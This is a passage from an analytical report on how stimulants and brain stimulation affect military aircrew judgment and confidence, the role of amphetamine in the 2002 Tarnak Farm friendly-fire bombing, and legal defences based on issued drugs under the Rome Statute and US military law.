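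Participants found the best collection about half the time. The drugs did not significantly change that, but they slightly lowered the value of the collections people settled for. People made about seven more moves per problem on dextroamphetamine than on the placebo, and people on methylphenidate spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones without it. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were smaller and not statistically significant. Each move achieved less on all three drugs. Bowman and colleagues attributed this decline to a less systematic search, because the first full knapsack people packed on the drugs shared fewer items with the best one.

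The average also hid a reversal, in which people who made better moves than most on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while weaker players moved up. *Off-label and investigational drugs in the treatment of gambling disorder* describes a small trial with a similar split. Among 20 people with gambling disorder, modafinil reduced risky decisions in the highly impulsive and increased them in the less impulsive. People with gambling disorder are a poor model for aircrew, but air forces select for steadiness and skill, and in both experiments the people who started out better did worse on the drug. A trial that reports only a squadron's average could miss this effect.

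### Calibration and overconfidence

People with impaired judgment can still act safely if they know it is impaired. Psychologists call the match between confidence and accuracy *calibration*. When well-calibrated people are 80 percent confident in their answers, about 80 percent of those answers are right. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers.

Suppose an operator has to identify 100 vehicles and must ask a colleague to check any identification he is less than 90 percent sure of. After a sleepless night and no drug, he gets 60 right. He knows he is struggling and rates his confidence at 60 percent each time, so his overconfidence is zero. He refers all 100 vehicles to his colleague, who checks all 40 mistakes. On a stimulant, he gets 80 right but feels 95 percent sure each time, so his overconfidence is 15 points. He refers none of the vehicles, and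 his 20 mistakes go unchecked. The strikes are more dangerous on the drug, even though he identifies more vehicles correctly.

The figures are invented, but there is evidence of an effect like this. Baranski and Pigeau (1997) kept people awake for 64 hours and had them do a visual judgment task and difficult mental arithmetic. Pigeau, Naitoh and colleagues (1995), in *Modafinil, d-amphetamine and placebo during 64 hours of sustained mental work*, appear to describe the same trial, with 41 military volunteers. Those on the placebo got worse at the tasks but remained good judges of how they were doing, and so did those on 20 milligrams of dextroamphetamine. Those on 300 milligrams of modafinil overestimated their performance, especially two to four hours after the dose.

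This result is awkward for the US Air Force, which has since replaced dextroamphetamine with modafinil. Modafinil is less likely to be abused, but this evidence suggests that dextroamphetamine, unlike modafinil, leaves people able to judge themselves accurately. The B-2 pilots' good opinion of dextroamphetamine is therefore more credible than similar praise for modafinil would be from pilots taking it.

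Later findings have been weaker. Baranski, Pigeau and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance*, gave about 300 milligrams of modafinil to 18 rested adults. Their confidence in individual answers was well calibrated. They tended to overrate their performance on whole tasks, but not to a statistically significant degree. Perhaps modafinil causes overconfidence only in tired people, or perhaps the sample was too small to reveal a small effect. *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving* tested sleep-deprived volunteers and found that modafinil helped their driving somewhat but may have made them overconfident about it.

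*Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (2025) reports the most relevant recent trial, which tested the drug modafinil on student pilots. Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues ran it for the Belgian military, which was preparing rules for giving the drug to aircrew on deployment. Eleven students stayed awake for 24 hours on two occasions, taking 200 milligrams of modafinil at both 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. on one and a placebo on the other. They took a vigilance test repeatedly, predicting their performance beforehand and rating it afterwards.

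The drug kept them alert. At 4 a.m. they missed or were slow to answer about 3 signals per test on modafinil, compared with 12 on the placebo. On the placebo, the slower their reactions were, the worse they tended to rate their performance. The correlation was −0.35 for predictions and −0.47 for ratings afterwards, where −1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. On modafinil, their ratings had no reliable correlation with their reaction times.

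Van Cutsem and colleagues concluded that the students overestimated themselves on modafinil, but the correlations can't show that. Ratings on a scale from "poorly" to "extremely well" can't be converted to milliseconds, so there is no way to measure how far they were too high. The missing correlation shows only that ratings no longer rose and fell with performance. The researchers acknowledged that this could be because reaction times varied much less on the drug, which left the students less variation to detect. All eleven students also guessed correctly which night they had taken modafinil, so their expectations may have affected their ratings.

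At each test the students also said whether they felt safe to fly. They answered no about 15 percent of the time on the placebo and 7 percent on modafinil, a difference just short of statistical significance. Nobody tested their flying, so the extra confidence may have been justified. The researchers recommended testing the drug on each pilot before he uses it at work, and studying overconfidence in war games. Individual testing looks practical for alertness, because the benefit varied a lot between students but was very stable for each one. It is unknown whether effects on self-assessment are equally stable.

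A drug could plausibly distort confidence separately from performance. In *Noradrenergic and Dopaminergic modulation of meta-cognition and meta-control*, propranolol, a drug that blocks some of noradrenaline's effects, seemed to change how well people's confidence matched their accuracy on a visual task, without significantly changing the accuracy. L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, had no such effect. The evidence on modafinil is mixed. *Sleep deprivation*, a 2026 review, reports that it improves pilots' judgment of risk after sleep loss, but also says it may cause overconfidence.

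### Why overconfidence matters more for a supervisor

A pilot flying by hand notices his errors quickly because the altimeter shows that he is drifting. A weapons supervisor often gets no such feedback, and may learn days later, or never, that he approved a strike on the wrong truck. In the meantime, he can rely only on how certain he feels to decide when to look again, ask a colleague, or reject the software's recommendation.

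Sleepiness is normally a warning, to a tired officer and to anyone who sees him yawn, that his judgment may be impaired. A stimulant removes that warning, but the card-game results suggest that it may not restore his judgment. If it does not, his commander would see an alert officer who reports that he is fine, and would have no reason to relieve him.

Overconfidence also affects whether the operator can respond to reasons. The possibility that he has misidentified the truck is a strong reason to hold fire, and an overconfident operator is less able to recognise it, however well he responds to other reasons. The operator in the imaginary case took his tablet five hours earlier, so he was just past the period in which Baranski and Pigeau saw the most overconfidence. An air force that gives out tablets shortly before the critical part of a mission would put its crews in the middle of that period.

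The danger is manageable if procedures don't depend on self-assessment. In the example of the 100 vehicles, the stimulant did harm only because the operator decided which identifications needed checking. If a colleague had checked all of them, or a random half, the drug's effect on accuracy would have been purely beneficial. Such checks take time, though, and a commander who is short of people is more likely to hand out stimulants than to assign a second person to check.

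### Brain stimulation and the risk-taking soldiers

Writers on brain stimulation and judgment often warn that stimulation improves one ability at the expense of another. Kamieński (2026) gives this warning in *All Too Quiet on the Western Neuroenhancement Front*, even though he wants the United States and its allies to speed up military research on stimulation. He cites a study of active-duty soldiers in which stimulation improved attention, reaction time and accuracy but also increased risk-taking.

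*Limitations associated with transcranial direct current stimulation for enhancement* (Duffy, Feltman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on 27 well-rested soldiers at a US Army laboratory in Alabama. Each soldier had three sessions with an electrode over the left side of the forehead, above a region involved in planning and self-control. In one session, a current of two milliamperes flowed for 30 minutes in the direction that usually makes brain cells more excitable. In another, it flowed the opposite way. The third was a sham, in which the equipment switched off after about a minute. Neither the soldiers nor the staff running the sessions knew which was which.

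Currents in both directions made the soldiers faster and more accurate at matching digits and symbols to a key, which the researchers used as a test of executive function. The current that usually dampens excitability also shortened the strings of digits that they could remember. The evidence for risk-taking came from a different task, about an hour after the current had stopped. The soldiers made five choices between a smaller sum of imaginary money at once and a larger sum later. This is a test of impatience more than of risk. Researchers summarise the answers with a discount rate, *k*, using the formula

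value now = amount ÷ (1 + *k* × days of delay).

The men's average *k* was 0.016 after the sham, which makes $1,000 in thirty days worth about $676 today. After the stimulating current, their average was 0.084, which makes the same $1,000 worth only about $284. The increase occurred only in the men. The women's average fell slightly, from 0.025 to 0.022.

The men's average is also misleading, because its rise came almost entirely from one soldier, even though the statistical test gave a highly significant result. Duffy and colleagues had excluded five soldiers with extreme results, leaving 11 men and 11 women. The men's standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.243, about three times their average. Since their discount rates were not negative, one man must have had a rate of at least 0.7, and the other ten must have averaged about 0.02 or less, much as they had after the sham.

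Another test in the same study measured whether the soldiers could stop themselves from responding to a signal, and it showed no effect of stimulation on impulsiveness. Duffy and colleagues called for further study and acknowledged that experts dispute whether discounting tasks predict impulsive behaviour in real life. An article on defence policy left out much of this caution and described the result as "increased risk-taking behavior".

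No replication of the risk finding seems to have appeared. *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance* (van der Groen, Rafique and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eleven experiments from 2019 to 2024 that used military volunteers or military tasks. The experiments included tests of vigilance, visual search, multitasking and self-restraint, but none measured risk-taking or confidence.

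The review also casts doubt on the promised benefits. Of the nine experiments that passed current through the scalp, five either found no effect on behaviour or did not report one. The two with clearly positive results had only 16 and 12 participants. Larger trials did not confirm promising earlier results. Stimulation did not help 98 Australian soldiers detect threats, although it had seemed to help civilians, and it did not help 74 Americans, some of them military, who were training in visual search. Van der Groen and colleagues thought the simplest explanation was that the effects shrink in larger samples.

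There is no good evidence that electrical stimulation through the scalp makes operators reckless, and little evidence that it makes them better at their jobs. Air forces don't know enough to tell operators or their commanders how it affects judgment.

### From the laboratory to combat

In laboratory tasks, unlike in war, researchers know the right answer. They can tell that a player is drawing from a losing deck or that a pilot is 70 feet too low. They can also compare the same person with and without the drug, which nobody can do for a real strike. These tasks are good at showing when alertness recovers but another ability, such as learning from losses, does not.

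These experiments are much less reliable for predicting the size of the effect in combat. In Caldwell's five studies, both the harm from sleep loss and the benefit of the drug were smaller in the real helicopter than in the simulator, probably because real danger kept the pilots awake. Fear and urgency might similarly reduce the effect of a lost night on a drone crew, or they might add to the effect of the stimulant. Volunteers in these experiments also usually had to give up coffee, whereas soldiers often drink it while taking stimulant tablets.

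These findings may also not apply to trained operators, because most of the people who played the gambling games or packed knapsacks had no special training for those tasks. Kamieński cites an experiment in which brain stimulation made novice jazz musicians more creative but hindered accomplished ones. If weapons crews are more like the accomplished players, the effects on them could be the opposite of those found in beginners.

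The most serious gap is that none of the card, balloon or knapsack tasks tests whether an operator gives other people's lives the right weight. A card player risks his own winnings, which are usually small or imaginary, while an operator risks the lives of people on a bus. A stimulant might leave an operator's arithmetic and reaction time unchanged and still make him care less, or more, about the passengers.

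In a better experiment, trained crews would work through simulated strikes, some rested, some after 22 hours awake, and some equally tired but on modafinil. In some scenes a bus would pull up late, making refusal the correct decision. The crews would state their confidence before each decision. To reliably detect a drop in correct refusals from 90 to 80 percent, researchers would need about 200 bus scenes for each group, and more if the same few people made many of the decisions. That is a modest amount of simulator time for an air force that already gives its crews the drug.

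## Did amphetamines explain the Tarnak Farm bombing?

On the night of 17 April 2002, an American F-16 pilot who had taken dextroamphetamine bombed Canadian soldiers at Tarnak Farm, a training range near Kandahar, Afghanistan. He killed four and wounded eight. His lawyers argued that the drug had impaired his judgment.

The evidence doesn't show that amphetamine caused the bombing, though nobody has been able to rule it out. Two other explanations have much better support. Nobody had told the pilots about the exercise, and one of them attacked while his controllers were still trying to find out what he was looking at.

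### From the first flashes to the bomb

Majors William Umbach and Harry Schmidt belonged to the 170th Fighter Squadron of the Illinois Air National Guard. Umbach led the pair, and Schmidt, his wingman, had taught at the Navy's "Top Gun" school. They took off from the Gulf region at 15:20 GMT and patrolled north-eastern Afghanistan in case ground troops needed air support. At about 21:00 GMT, or about 1:30 a.m. in Kandahar, they turned south-west towards a tanker aircraft and home. They had been in the air for almost six hours.

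A company of Princess Patricia's Canadian Light Infantry was training that night with live ammunition at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda camp 4.5 kilometres south of Kandahar airfield. At 21:15 one section began moving up a ditch, firing at targets with weapons including a shoulder-fired anti-tank launcher. The jets were at about 20,000 feet, and a Canadian captain later testified that the fire could climb only a few thousand feet before burning out.

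Canada's Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry reconstructed the next few minutes using targeting video and recorded radio traffic. The table gives the main entries from its *Chronology of Events* (2002). The controller was aboard an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| about 21:21 | The pilots see fire from the ground and report it |
| 21:22:52 | Schmidt tries to fix the position with a sensor |
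| 21:23:34 | Schmidt asks to attack with his 20 mm cannon |
| 21:23:42 | The controller tells the pilots to "standby" |
| 21:23:45 | Umbach reminds Schmidt to make sure the target is not friendly |
| 21:24:50 | The Canadians fire their last anti-tank round |
| 21:25:00 | The controller says "hold fire" and asks for more details |
| 21:25:04 | Schmidt reports men and an artillery piece firing at the jets, and declares self-defence |
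| 21:25:17 | Umbach reminds him to check his weapon settings |
| 21:25:39 | Schmidt releases a 500-pound laser-guided bomb |
| 21:26:01 | The bomb hits the edge of the ditch |
| 21:26:11 | The controller orders the jets to disengage: "Friendlies Kandahar" |

Schmidt waited a minute and a half after asking to fire, then declared self-defence four seconds after the order to hold fire. By the Canadian timings, another 35 seconds passed before he released the bomb. US Central Command, which oversaw the war, put that interval at about five seconds, according to a series of news items ending with Air Force Magazine's *"Friendly Fire" Pilot Loses Appeal* (2004). The difference matters to any argument about whether he acted in haste, because a pilot can break off an attack in 35 seconds.

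Two or three minutes after the explosion, Schmidt told Umbach that he hoped it had been the right thing to do. Umbach agreed.

### What the pilots had taken

Both sides accepted that the Air Force had given the two pilots amphetamine. The San Francisco Chronicle's *'Go' Pills for F-16 Pilots Get Close Look* (2003) quoted Central Command's report, which confirmed that both men had prescriptions for amphetamine "go pills" and for "no-go" pills, the sedatives that help crews sleep afterwards. Both had complained about the round-the-clock operations. The newspaper added that each man took a dose of amphetamine during the flight. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Pilots used pep pills before friendly fire bombing* reported that Umbach's lawyer, David Beck, raised the pills himself when the military hearing opened.

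The Chronicle gave neither the dose nor when it was taken, but a survey of 19 F-16 pilots suggests what was usual. Nearly all of them came from another squadron that supported the Afghan war in the first half of 2002. *Fatigue and Use of Go/Nogo Pills in F-16 Pilots* (Schultz and Miller, 2004) reported that flight surgeons supplied 5-milligram tablets for sorties longer than eight hours. A pilot could take a second tablet if the first had not made him alert enough after 15 minutes. Command policy then suggested another every four hours until landing. All 16 pilots who used the drug took it on the way back to base or before landing, and Umbach and Schmidt were also on their way back.

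If similar rules applied to the pilots, they were taking 5 or 10 milligrams of amphetamine at a time. Even 20 milligrams did not make people reckless in the laboratory balloon game.

### The lawyers' argument

Schmidt's lawyers, Gittins, Moushon and Key (2004), in *Appeal of Nonjudicial Punishment*, blamed the pills as part of a wider attack on his commanders. Their argument had four steps:

1. The flights to Afghanistan broke Air Force limits on a lone pilot's working day, and Air Combat Command directed crews to take amphetamine so that they could stay alert.
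2. The consent form did not warn pilots against taking the drug while operating vehicles or doing anything hazardous.
3. The drug made Schmidt misjudge how long the firing had lasted and act sooner than he otherwise would have.
4. The commanders behind the policy therefore probably contributed to the accident.

The third step relied on Dr Lipman, an expert the defence had hired, and was a stronger claim than the lawyers had made at the start. In January 2003 Charles Gittins, the lead lawyer, told the Chronicle that he didn't know whether the drug had affected the pilots' perceptions, and he acknowledged that the issue was not central to his case.

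The Air Force denied the first step. Its spokeswoman, Colonel Alvina Mitchell, told the Chronicle that use was voluntary, safe and closely monitored. She said the service had never attributed an accident to stimulants but had cited fatigue as a contributing cause in nearly 100. (Accident figures miss most bad targeting decisions.) Flying Safety (2003), the Air Force's accident-prevention magazine, also told aircrew that the service did not require go pills "under any circumstance".

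### What consent was worth

*Flying Safety* described the consent procedure in March 2003, while the case was pending. The senior flight surgeon and the wing commander had to approve the drug for a particular mission or period. A pilot who thought he might use it learned about its effects, signed an informed consent form, and took a test dose on the ground to check for bad reactions. He made the final decision about whether to take it in the air. Schultz and Miller confirm that aircrew were already doing ground tests at the time of the bombing.

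The complaint about the missing warning has some merit. The Chronicle quoted the manufacturer's caution that the drug could impair a patient's ability to engage in "potentially hazardous activities such as operating machinery or vehicles", which a pilot would want to know before deciding whether to sign. *Flying Safety*'s article promised readers an informed choice and mentioned abuse and side effects, but it did not repeat this caution.

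But the omission bears more on the quality of his consent than on the cause of the bombing. A manufacturer prints such a warning for every patient, and most patients can stay away from machinery. The warning isn't evidence of whether a tired pilot flies better with or without the tablet. The helicopter tests had answered that question for following instructions, but not for choosing targets.

Pilots could find it hard to refuse the drug. Dawn's *US pilots are drugged, says report* (2002) summarised an article in the London *Independent*, which said that the Air Force could keep pilots who refused it off a mission. That is a serious penalty for a fighter pilot in wartime. At a meeting of pilots in Schmidt's wing in the week before the bombing, at least one complained that commanders were ignoring the rules on rest. According to *Fatigue dogged U.S. pilots* (2002), the pilot learned that the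 command would not look favourably on more questions about rest, and the pilots were advised to see a flight surgeon about pills.

On the other hand, three of the 19 pilots Schultz and Miller surveyed reported taking no go pills on long sorties, and 16 said they could fly a long mission without them. In that squadron, at least, a pilot could apparently decline the pills and keep flying. But a flight surgeon with no research experience wrote the survey, and she suspected the pilots were more exhausted than they admitted. Schmidt's squadron may also have been less willing to let pilots decline.

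"Compulsory" therefore seems too strong. The pilots had a choice about taking the tablet, but very little choice about the schedule that made them want it. Schmidt's lawyers alleged that the Air Force flew these very long missions to avoid leaving the whole job to Navy aircraft carriers. If that is true, rivalry between the services was part of the reason for the decision that exhausted the pilots, and the men who made that decision were not flying the missions.

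### From manslaughter charges to a fine

Two inquiries reported in June 2002. The joint American and Canadian board found that the pilots' lack of flight discipline caused the deaths and that failings in their immediate chain of command contributed (Kozaryn, 2002, *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident*). Canada's separate Board of Inquiry also put the main blame on the pilots.

In September Brigadier General Stephen Sargeant, who had co-led the joint board, brought criminal charges. Each pilot faced four counts of involuntary manslaughter, eight of assault, and one of dereliction of duty (Elliott, 2003, *'Friendly fire' hearing to begin*). The possible sentence was 64 years.

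An Article 32 hearing, a preliminary hearing in military law, followed in January 2003 at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. It is roughly like a civilian grand jury, except that the accused can attend and cross-examine witnesses. An official testified that stimulants were the norm for Air Force pilots in combat, according to The Times' *Defense Puts 'Go Pills' On Trial* (2003). On 20 March the hearing officer, Colonel Patrick Rosenow, recommended administrative action rather than a court-martial.

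That advice did not bind Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson, the commander who had to decide. In June 2003 he reprimanded Umbach for leadership failures and recommended that the Air Force let him retire. He offered Schmidt nonjudicial punishment, in which a commander hears the case himself and can impose only minor penalties. Schmidt demanded a court-martial to clear his name, but withdrew the demand a year later. Schmidt spoke to Carlson for an hour on 1 July 2004. Carlson found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him $5,672.

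Schmidt's last appeal went to General Hal Hornburg, the head of Air Combat Command. Schmidt's lawyers objected that Hornburg was responsible for the pill policy and consent form they were complaining about. Hornburg rejected the appeal on 3 August.

### What the investigators made of the drug

The Chronicle reported that Central Command's investigators had ruled out the stimulants as a factor. It did not explain how, and it is hard to see how anyone could have. A blood test might have confirmed the dose, but it would not have shown what Schmidt would have done without the drug.

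The main text of the Canadian Board's report was classified, as the Board's chairman, the retired general Maurice Baril, explained in a *Letter from the President* (2002). The official copy of the executive summary has whole paragraphs blanked out, but a fuller version restores most of them. The restored passages deal with command failures and with orders on how to react to ground fire. Neither the restored *Executive Summary* (2002) nor the Board's *Detailed Findings* (2002) mentions amphetamine or fatigue. This omission is weak evidence that the drug was harmless, because the pilots, whom Canada could not compel to appear, declined to testify to either inquiry, and Schmidt gave the Canadians only a limited written response.

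Rosenow's recommendation did not support the go-pill defence either. *Air Force Magazine* reported that he based it on a lack of sufficient evidence for a trial, and its account of his report includes no finding about the drug.

Carlson's reprimand did not discuss the drug. It accused Schmidt of "willful misconduct", as quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*, and of using self-defence as a pretext. The written material before Carlson had included a section on amphetamine and night-vision goggles, but he dismissed all the material together, writing that it merely illustrated Schmidt's lack of flight discipline. In Carlson's view, Schmidt knew what he was doing and had an excuse ready, which leaves no room for altered judgment.

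Schmidt's lawyers replied that no witness had doubted his sincerity, and that when they asked Sargeant himself at the hearing, he denied alleging a pretext.

### The drug against the other explanations

The best-supported explanation for the mistaken identity is missing information. Neither the F-16 pilots nor the AWACS crew knew about the range. The Canadian Board found that planners in Schmidt's squadron had unnecessarily filtered out airspace information that might have prevented the bombing. A senior officer from the air operations centre testified that the pilots' required reading mentioned live firing by coalition troops, and that he assumed every pilot who had read it knew of Tarnak Farm. But the officer who relayed instructions to the pilots testified that he had never heard of the place. Without that information, even a rested pilot who had taken no amphetamines could have mistaken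 the flashes for enemy fire.

The Board thought expectation had made the error worse. Schmidt mistook an infantry section for an anti-aircraft weapon. He had also failed to mark the position properly, so he couldn't send the controllers coordinates that might have led them to connect the flashes with the exercise.

Missing information does not explain why Schmidt didn't wait. Central Command's investigators interviewed other F-16 pilots and concluded that they would have climbed and left the area, whereas Schmidt descended. His haste is easier to understand if he believed someone was shooting at Umbach, but the investigators noted that neither pilot manoeuvred sharply to avoid the supposed fire.

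The strongest argument that the drug mattered is Lipman's claim that Schmidt misjudged how long the firing lasted and acted more quickly than he would have without the drug. Schmidt declared self-defence four seconds after an order to hold fire, which is consistent with that claim but also with impatience or fear. The rest of the timeline fits the claim less well, because he asked permission first, waited 90 seconds, and on the Canadian timings took another 35 seconds to line up the attack.

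Umbach, who was on the same flight and had taken the same drug, is a rough comparison. He urged Schmidt to make sure the target was not friendly, so the drug did not eliminate caution. But Umbach then helped with the weapon settings and did nothing to stop the attack. The comparison is also limited because the two men may have taken different doses, and only Schmidt had asked to shoot.

The drug's effects are almost impossible to separate from those of fatigue, since pilots take go pills when they are tired. *Flying Safety* warned that sleepiness is worst between about 2 and 5 a.m., and the bomb fell at 1:56 a.m. Kandahar time. Schmidt's lawyers said he had also been wearing night-vision goggles for five hours. If his judgment was impaired, a lost night's sleep could have been the cause, and the pill may have helped, harmed or made no difference.

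A little arithmetic shows how much evidence a firm answer would need. Let *R* be the rate of such errors among crews on the drug, divided by the rate among equally tired crews without it. If the drug only ever adds errors, the chance that it was responsible for any particular one is

1 − 1/*R*.

If the drug doubles the error rate, *R* is 2 and the chance that it caused the bombing is one in two. If it raises the rate by a fifth, the chance is one in six. Nobody has measured *R* for bombing decisions, and such errors are so rare that researchers could hardly estimate it from combat records. If the drug also prevents some errors by keeping pilots awake, *R* could be 1 or less even if the tablet caused this bombing.

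Schmidt's lawyers blamed the drug, but they also argued that his decision was reasonable given what he knew, and they cited an Air Force expert who agreed. If an undrugged pilot would reasonably have dropped the bomb too, the drug explains very little. Lawyers can make both arguments even if they conflict, but anyone investigating the causes has to choose between them. The evidence that the pilots lacked vital information is much stronger than the evidence that amphetamine distorted how they interpreted the information they had.

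The bombing is a discouraging case for human control even if the drug is ignored. Schmidt was able to control the outcome. He had a working radio, a colleague urging care, and an explicit instruction to hold fire. But he didn't know that the soldiers below were Canadian allies, which would have made him stop. It remains unclear whether the judgment was fully his, and Carlson punished him without settling that question.

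### What happened to the go pills

The Air Force had authorised dextroamphetamine for tired pilots as early as 1961. Flight surgeons gave 5-milligram doses to the crews of radar-jamming aircraft for the 1986 raid on Libya. Surveys found that roughly half of American fighter pilots took amphetamines during the 1991 Gulf War, the Chronicle reported. Some commanders worried about addiction and forbade the pills, although Air Force medical officials later said they had no evidence that any of their aviators had become addicted to Dexedrine, the brand the pilots used. By late 1996 F-117 pilots were taking the pills on an 18-hour flight to Kuwait.

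Pilots continued to take amphetamines after the bombing. Less than a year later, *Flying Safety* defended the pills and called dextroamphetamine one of the best choices available. Eleven of the pilots Schultz and Miller studied had decided in the air when to take a tablet, and only six had planned ahead. The researchers urged pilots to write a plan before take-off so that they would not have to judge their own fatigue while tired.

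Accounts differ on when modafinil replaced dextroamphetamine, but official papers rule out the earliest dates for a general switch. In March 2003 *Flying Safety* wrote that modafinil "may someday be an alternative" and that the military needed more research before using it widely. Schultz and Miller's report of April 2004 still named dextroamphetamine as the approved stimulant for aircrew. The switch therefore came between then and 2012. Britain may have moved sooner. Salon's *Wired awake* (July 2004) reported that the British Ministry of Defence had been buying a new stimulant in bulk.

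None of these papers connects the American switch to modafinil with the Tarnak Farm bombing. *Flying Safety* listed the drug's advantages as a lower risk of dependence, less disturbance of later sleep, and no rise in heart rate or blood pressure. It did not mention whether pilots taking it would be better at judging when to hold fire.

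## Can a soldier be excused because of a drug or device the military issued?

A court can excuse a soldier, but only if the drug or device affected his mind far more than go pills normally do. The usual test is whether he could still understand what he was doing and know that it was wrong. A pilot who is overconfident, hasty or careless about risk can usually do both. American courts-martial have heard pleas based on issued or prescribed drugs, but the best-documented cases concern an assault after a night out and the stabbing of a sleeping recruit. No court appears to have excused anyone for an unlawful attack on a target because of an issued stimulant, and the Tarnak Farm case ended without a trial.

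### Act, intention and capacity

A defendant who blames a drug or device may be claiming that he did not act, that he had no guilty mind, or that he lacked the capacity to understand or control his conduct.

The drone operator with 40 seconds to decide about the truck might have one of three defences. If a seizure jerks his finger onto the button, he has not acted at all, which lawyers call automatism. If he presses the button on purpose but doesn't know about the bus, he has acted but may lack a guilty mind. If he sees the passengers and fires because a drug makes him hear voices ordering him to, he meant to kill them, so his defence has to be incapacity.

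Many mistaken strikes never raise the question of capacity. The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge, according to the text in the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law*. A mistake about the facts is a defence if it means that the person lacked the required intent and knowledge. An operator who never noticed the bus did not intentionally attack civilians, whatever made him miss it, so he has not committed that crime and needs no excuse. The same applies if modafinil made him too sure that the truck carried a mortar crew.

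Incapacity therefore matters mainly for people who knew what they were attacking. National military law also punishes some carelessness. An American soldier, for example, can commit dereliction of duty through neglect, so an honest mistake will not always protect him from conviction.

### The Rome Statute's tests

Article 31(1)(a) covers mental illness. At the time of the act, the person must have had a mental disease or defect that destroyed their capacity either to appreciate the nature or unlawfulness of their conduct or to control that conduct so as to obey the law. Requiring that the capacity be destroyed sets a demanding standard, because someone who finds it much harder than usual to hold fire still has some capacity to do so.

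Article 31(1)(b) applies the same test to intoxication and adds an exception for prior fault. A person loses the defence if he became intoxicated voluntarily and either knew that this was likely to lead him to commit a crime within the court's jurisdiction or disregarded that risk. A pilot who freely swallows a tablet, with no reason to think it might lead him to commit a war crime, therefore keeps the defence. But he would find it hard to show that a tablet which left him able to fly the aircraft had destroyed his capacity to understand or control his actions.

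The ICC has been strict about this kind of evidence. Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, pleaded mental illness and duress. The judges convicted him in 2021, reasoning partly that he had carefully planned complex operations, which they thought incompatible with the disorder he claimed. Releasing a guided bomb also takes a series of deliberate steps, so a prosecutor could use the same argument against almost any weapons operator.

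### The American military rules

Courts-martial apply a similar test, except that theirs does not mention self-control. Under Article 50a of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the accused must prove by clear and convincing evidence that a severe mental disease or defect left him unable to appreciate the nature and quality of his acts, or their wrongfulness. A soldier who knew that a killing was wrong but could not stop himself might therefore have a defence in The Hague but not before a court-martial.

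American military courts also recognise involuntary intoxication as a defence. In *United States v. MacDonald* (2014), the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces held that the accused must have taken the intoxicant involuntarily and that it must have left him unable to appreciate what he was doing or that it was wrong. He need not have a mental disease. The court counts intoxication as involuntary when the person did not know how the substance would affect him, even if he took it deliberately.

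| Defence | Cause | Effect on the person | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute, illness | Mental disease or defect | Destroys capacity to understand or control conduct | Some capacity remained |
| Rome Statute, intoxication | Intoxication | The same | Some capacity remained, or he knowingly risked committing such a crime |
| US military, lack of mental responsibility | Severe mental disease or defect | Unable to appreciate the act or its wrongfulness | He understood both |
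| US military, involuntary intoxication | Drug taken unwillingly or in ignorance of its effect | The same | He understood both, or knew how the drug affected him |

Voluntary intoxication is not an excuse, but it can be evidence that the accused never formed a particular intention. The old Air Force case *United States v. Hernandez* allowed evidence of any degree of voluntary drunkenness for that purpose. Such evidence may therefore reduce premeditated murder to unpremeditated murder, but military rules do not let it reduce the crime further. A craving does not usually make drinking involuntary. According to *Voluntary Intoxication as a Criminal Defense Under Military Law*, a summary by the law firm UCMJ Defense, a compulsion caused by alcoholism is an excuse only if the alcoholism amounts to a severe mental disease or defect.

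### A drugged intent and a harmless pill

Two English cases test the assumption that people deserve an excuse if their intoxication was not their fault.

In *R v Kingston*, a man who was sexually attracted to boys said that a blackmailer had secretly drugged him. The blackmailer then invited him to abuse a drugged fifteen-year-old, and he did. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in 1993, reasoning that he was not to blame if the drug had removed the inhibitions that normally restrained him. The House of Lords restored the conviction in 1994 because he had intended the assault, even if somebody else's drug had released that intent. The judges also worried that a defence of lost inhibition would be easy to fake and hard for a jury to test. They left his lack of blame to be considered at sentencing.

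Suppose an officer secretly gave a soldier a drug that removed his reluctance to kill, and the soldier then shot a prisoner, knowing what he was doing. Under the reasoning in *Kingston*, the soldier is guilty of murder. He would probably have no excuse under the Rome Statute either, unless the drug had destroyed his self-control. This is harsh, because he never agreed to take the drug, but the alternative would excuse people for acting on any desire that a drug had strengthened. The officer's guilt would not depend on whether the soldier was guilty.

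In *R v Hardie* (1984), a man took several of his former partner's Valium tablets to calm himself. She told him that they were old and would do him no harm. He then set fire to a wardrobe in her flat. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because the trial judge had treated the tablets like alcohol. Most people expect a sedative to make someone quieter, so the jury should have considered whether he was reckless to take it.

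A pilot with a go pill has a better claim to ignorance than Hardie, who had no prescription. A flight surgeon has told the pilot that the tablet is suitable, and he has tried one on the ground without a bad reaction. But amphetamine is a stimulant, and the Court of Appeal distinguished Valium, a sedative, from drugs that people generally know can make users aggressive or unpredictable. Hardie's mistake about Valium helped him only because he might not have had the state of mind that the offence required. If he had planned to kill someone with the fire, the drug would not have excused him, just as it did not excuse Kingston.

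### Is an issued pill voluntary?

After the Tarnak Farm bombing, people disagreed about how freely pilots could refuse go pills. General Merrill McPeak, who banned the pills when he led the Air Force, says in Reason's *What Would Yoda Do?* that he and most pilots he knew threw them away.

A direct order is the clearest case of involuntary use, but American commanders may not be allowed to give one. Federal law requires a service member's consent to a drug that regulators have not approved for the intended use, unless the president waives the requirement. In 2004 a judge halted compulsory anthrax vaccination because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not properly approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax. The FDA has not approved Dexedrine for fatigue either, according to a summary of an ABC News report by IRE (2022), an association of investigative journalists. An order to take it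 would therefore arguably need a presidential waiver, and a pilot who refused would have a reasonable defence. But refusing a lawful order to take a medicine is a crime, and military courts have upheld convictions of soldiers who refused the anthrax vaccine.

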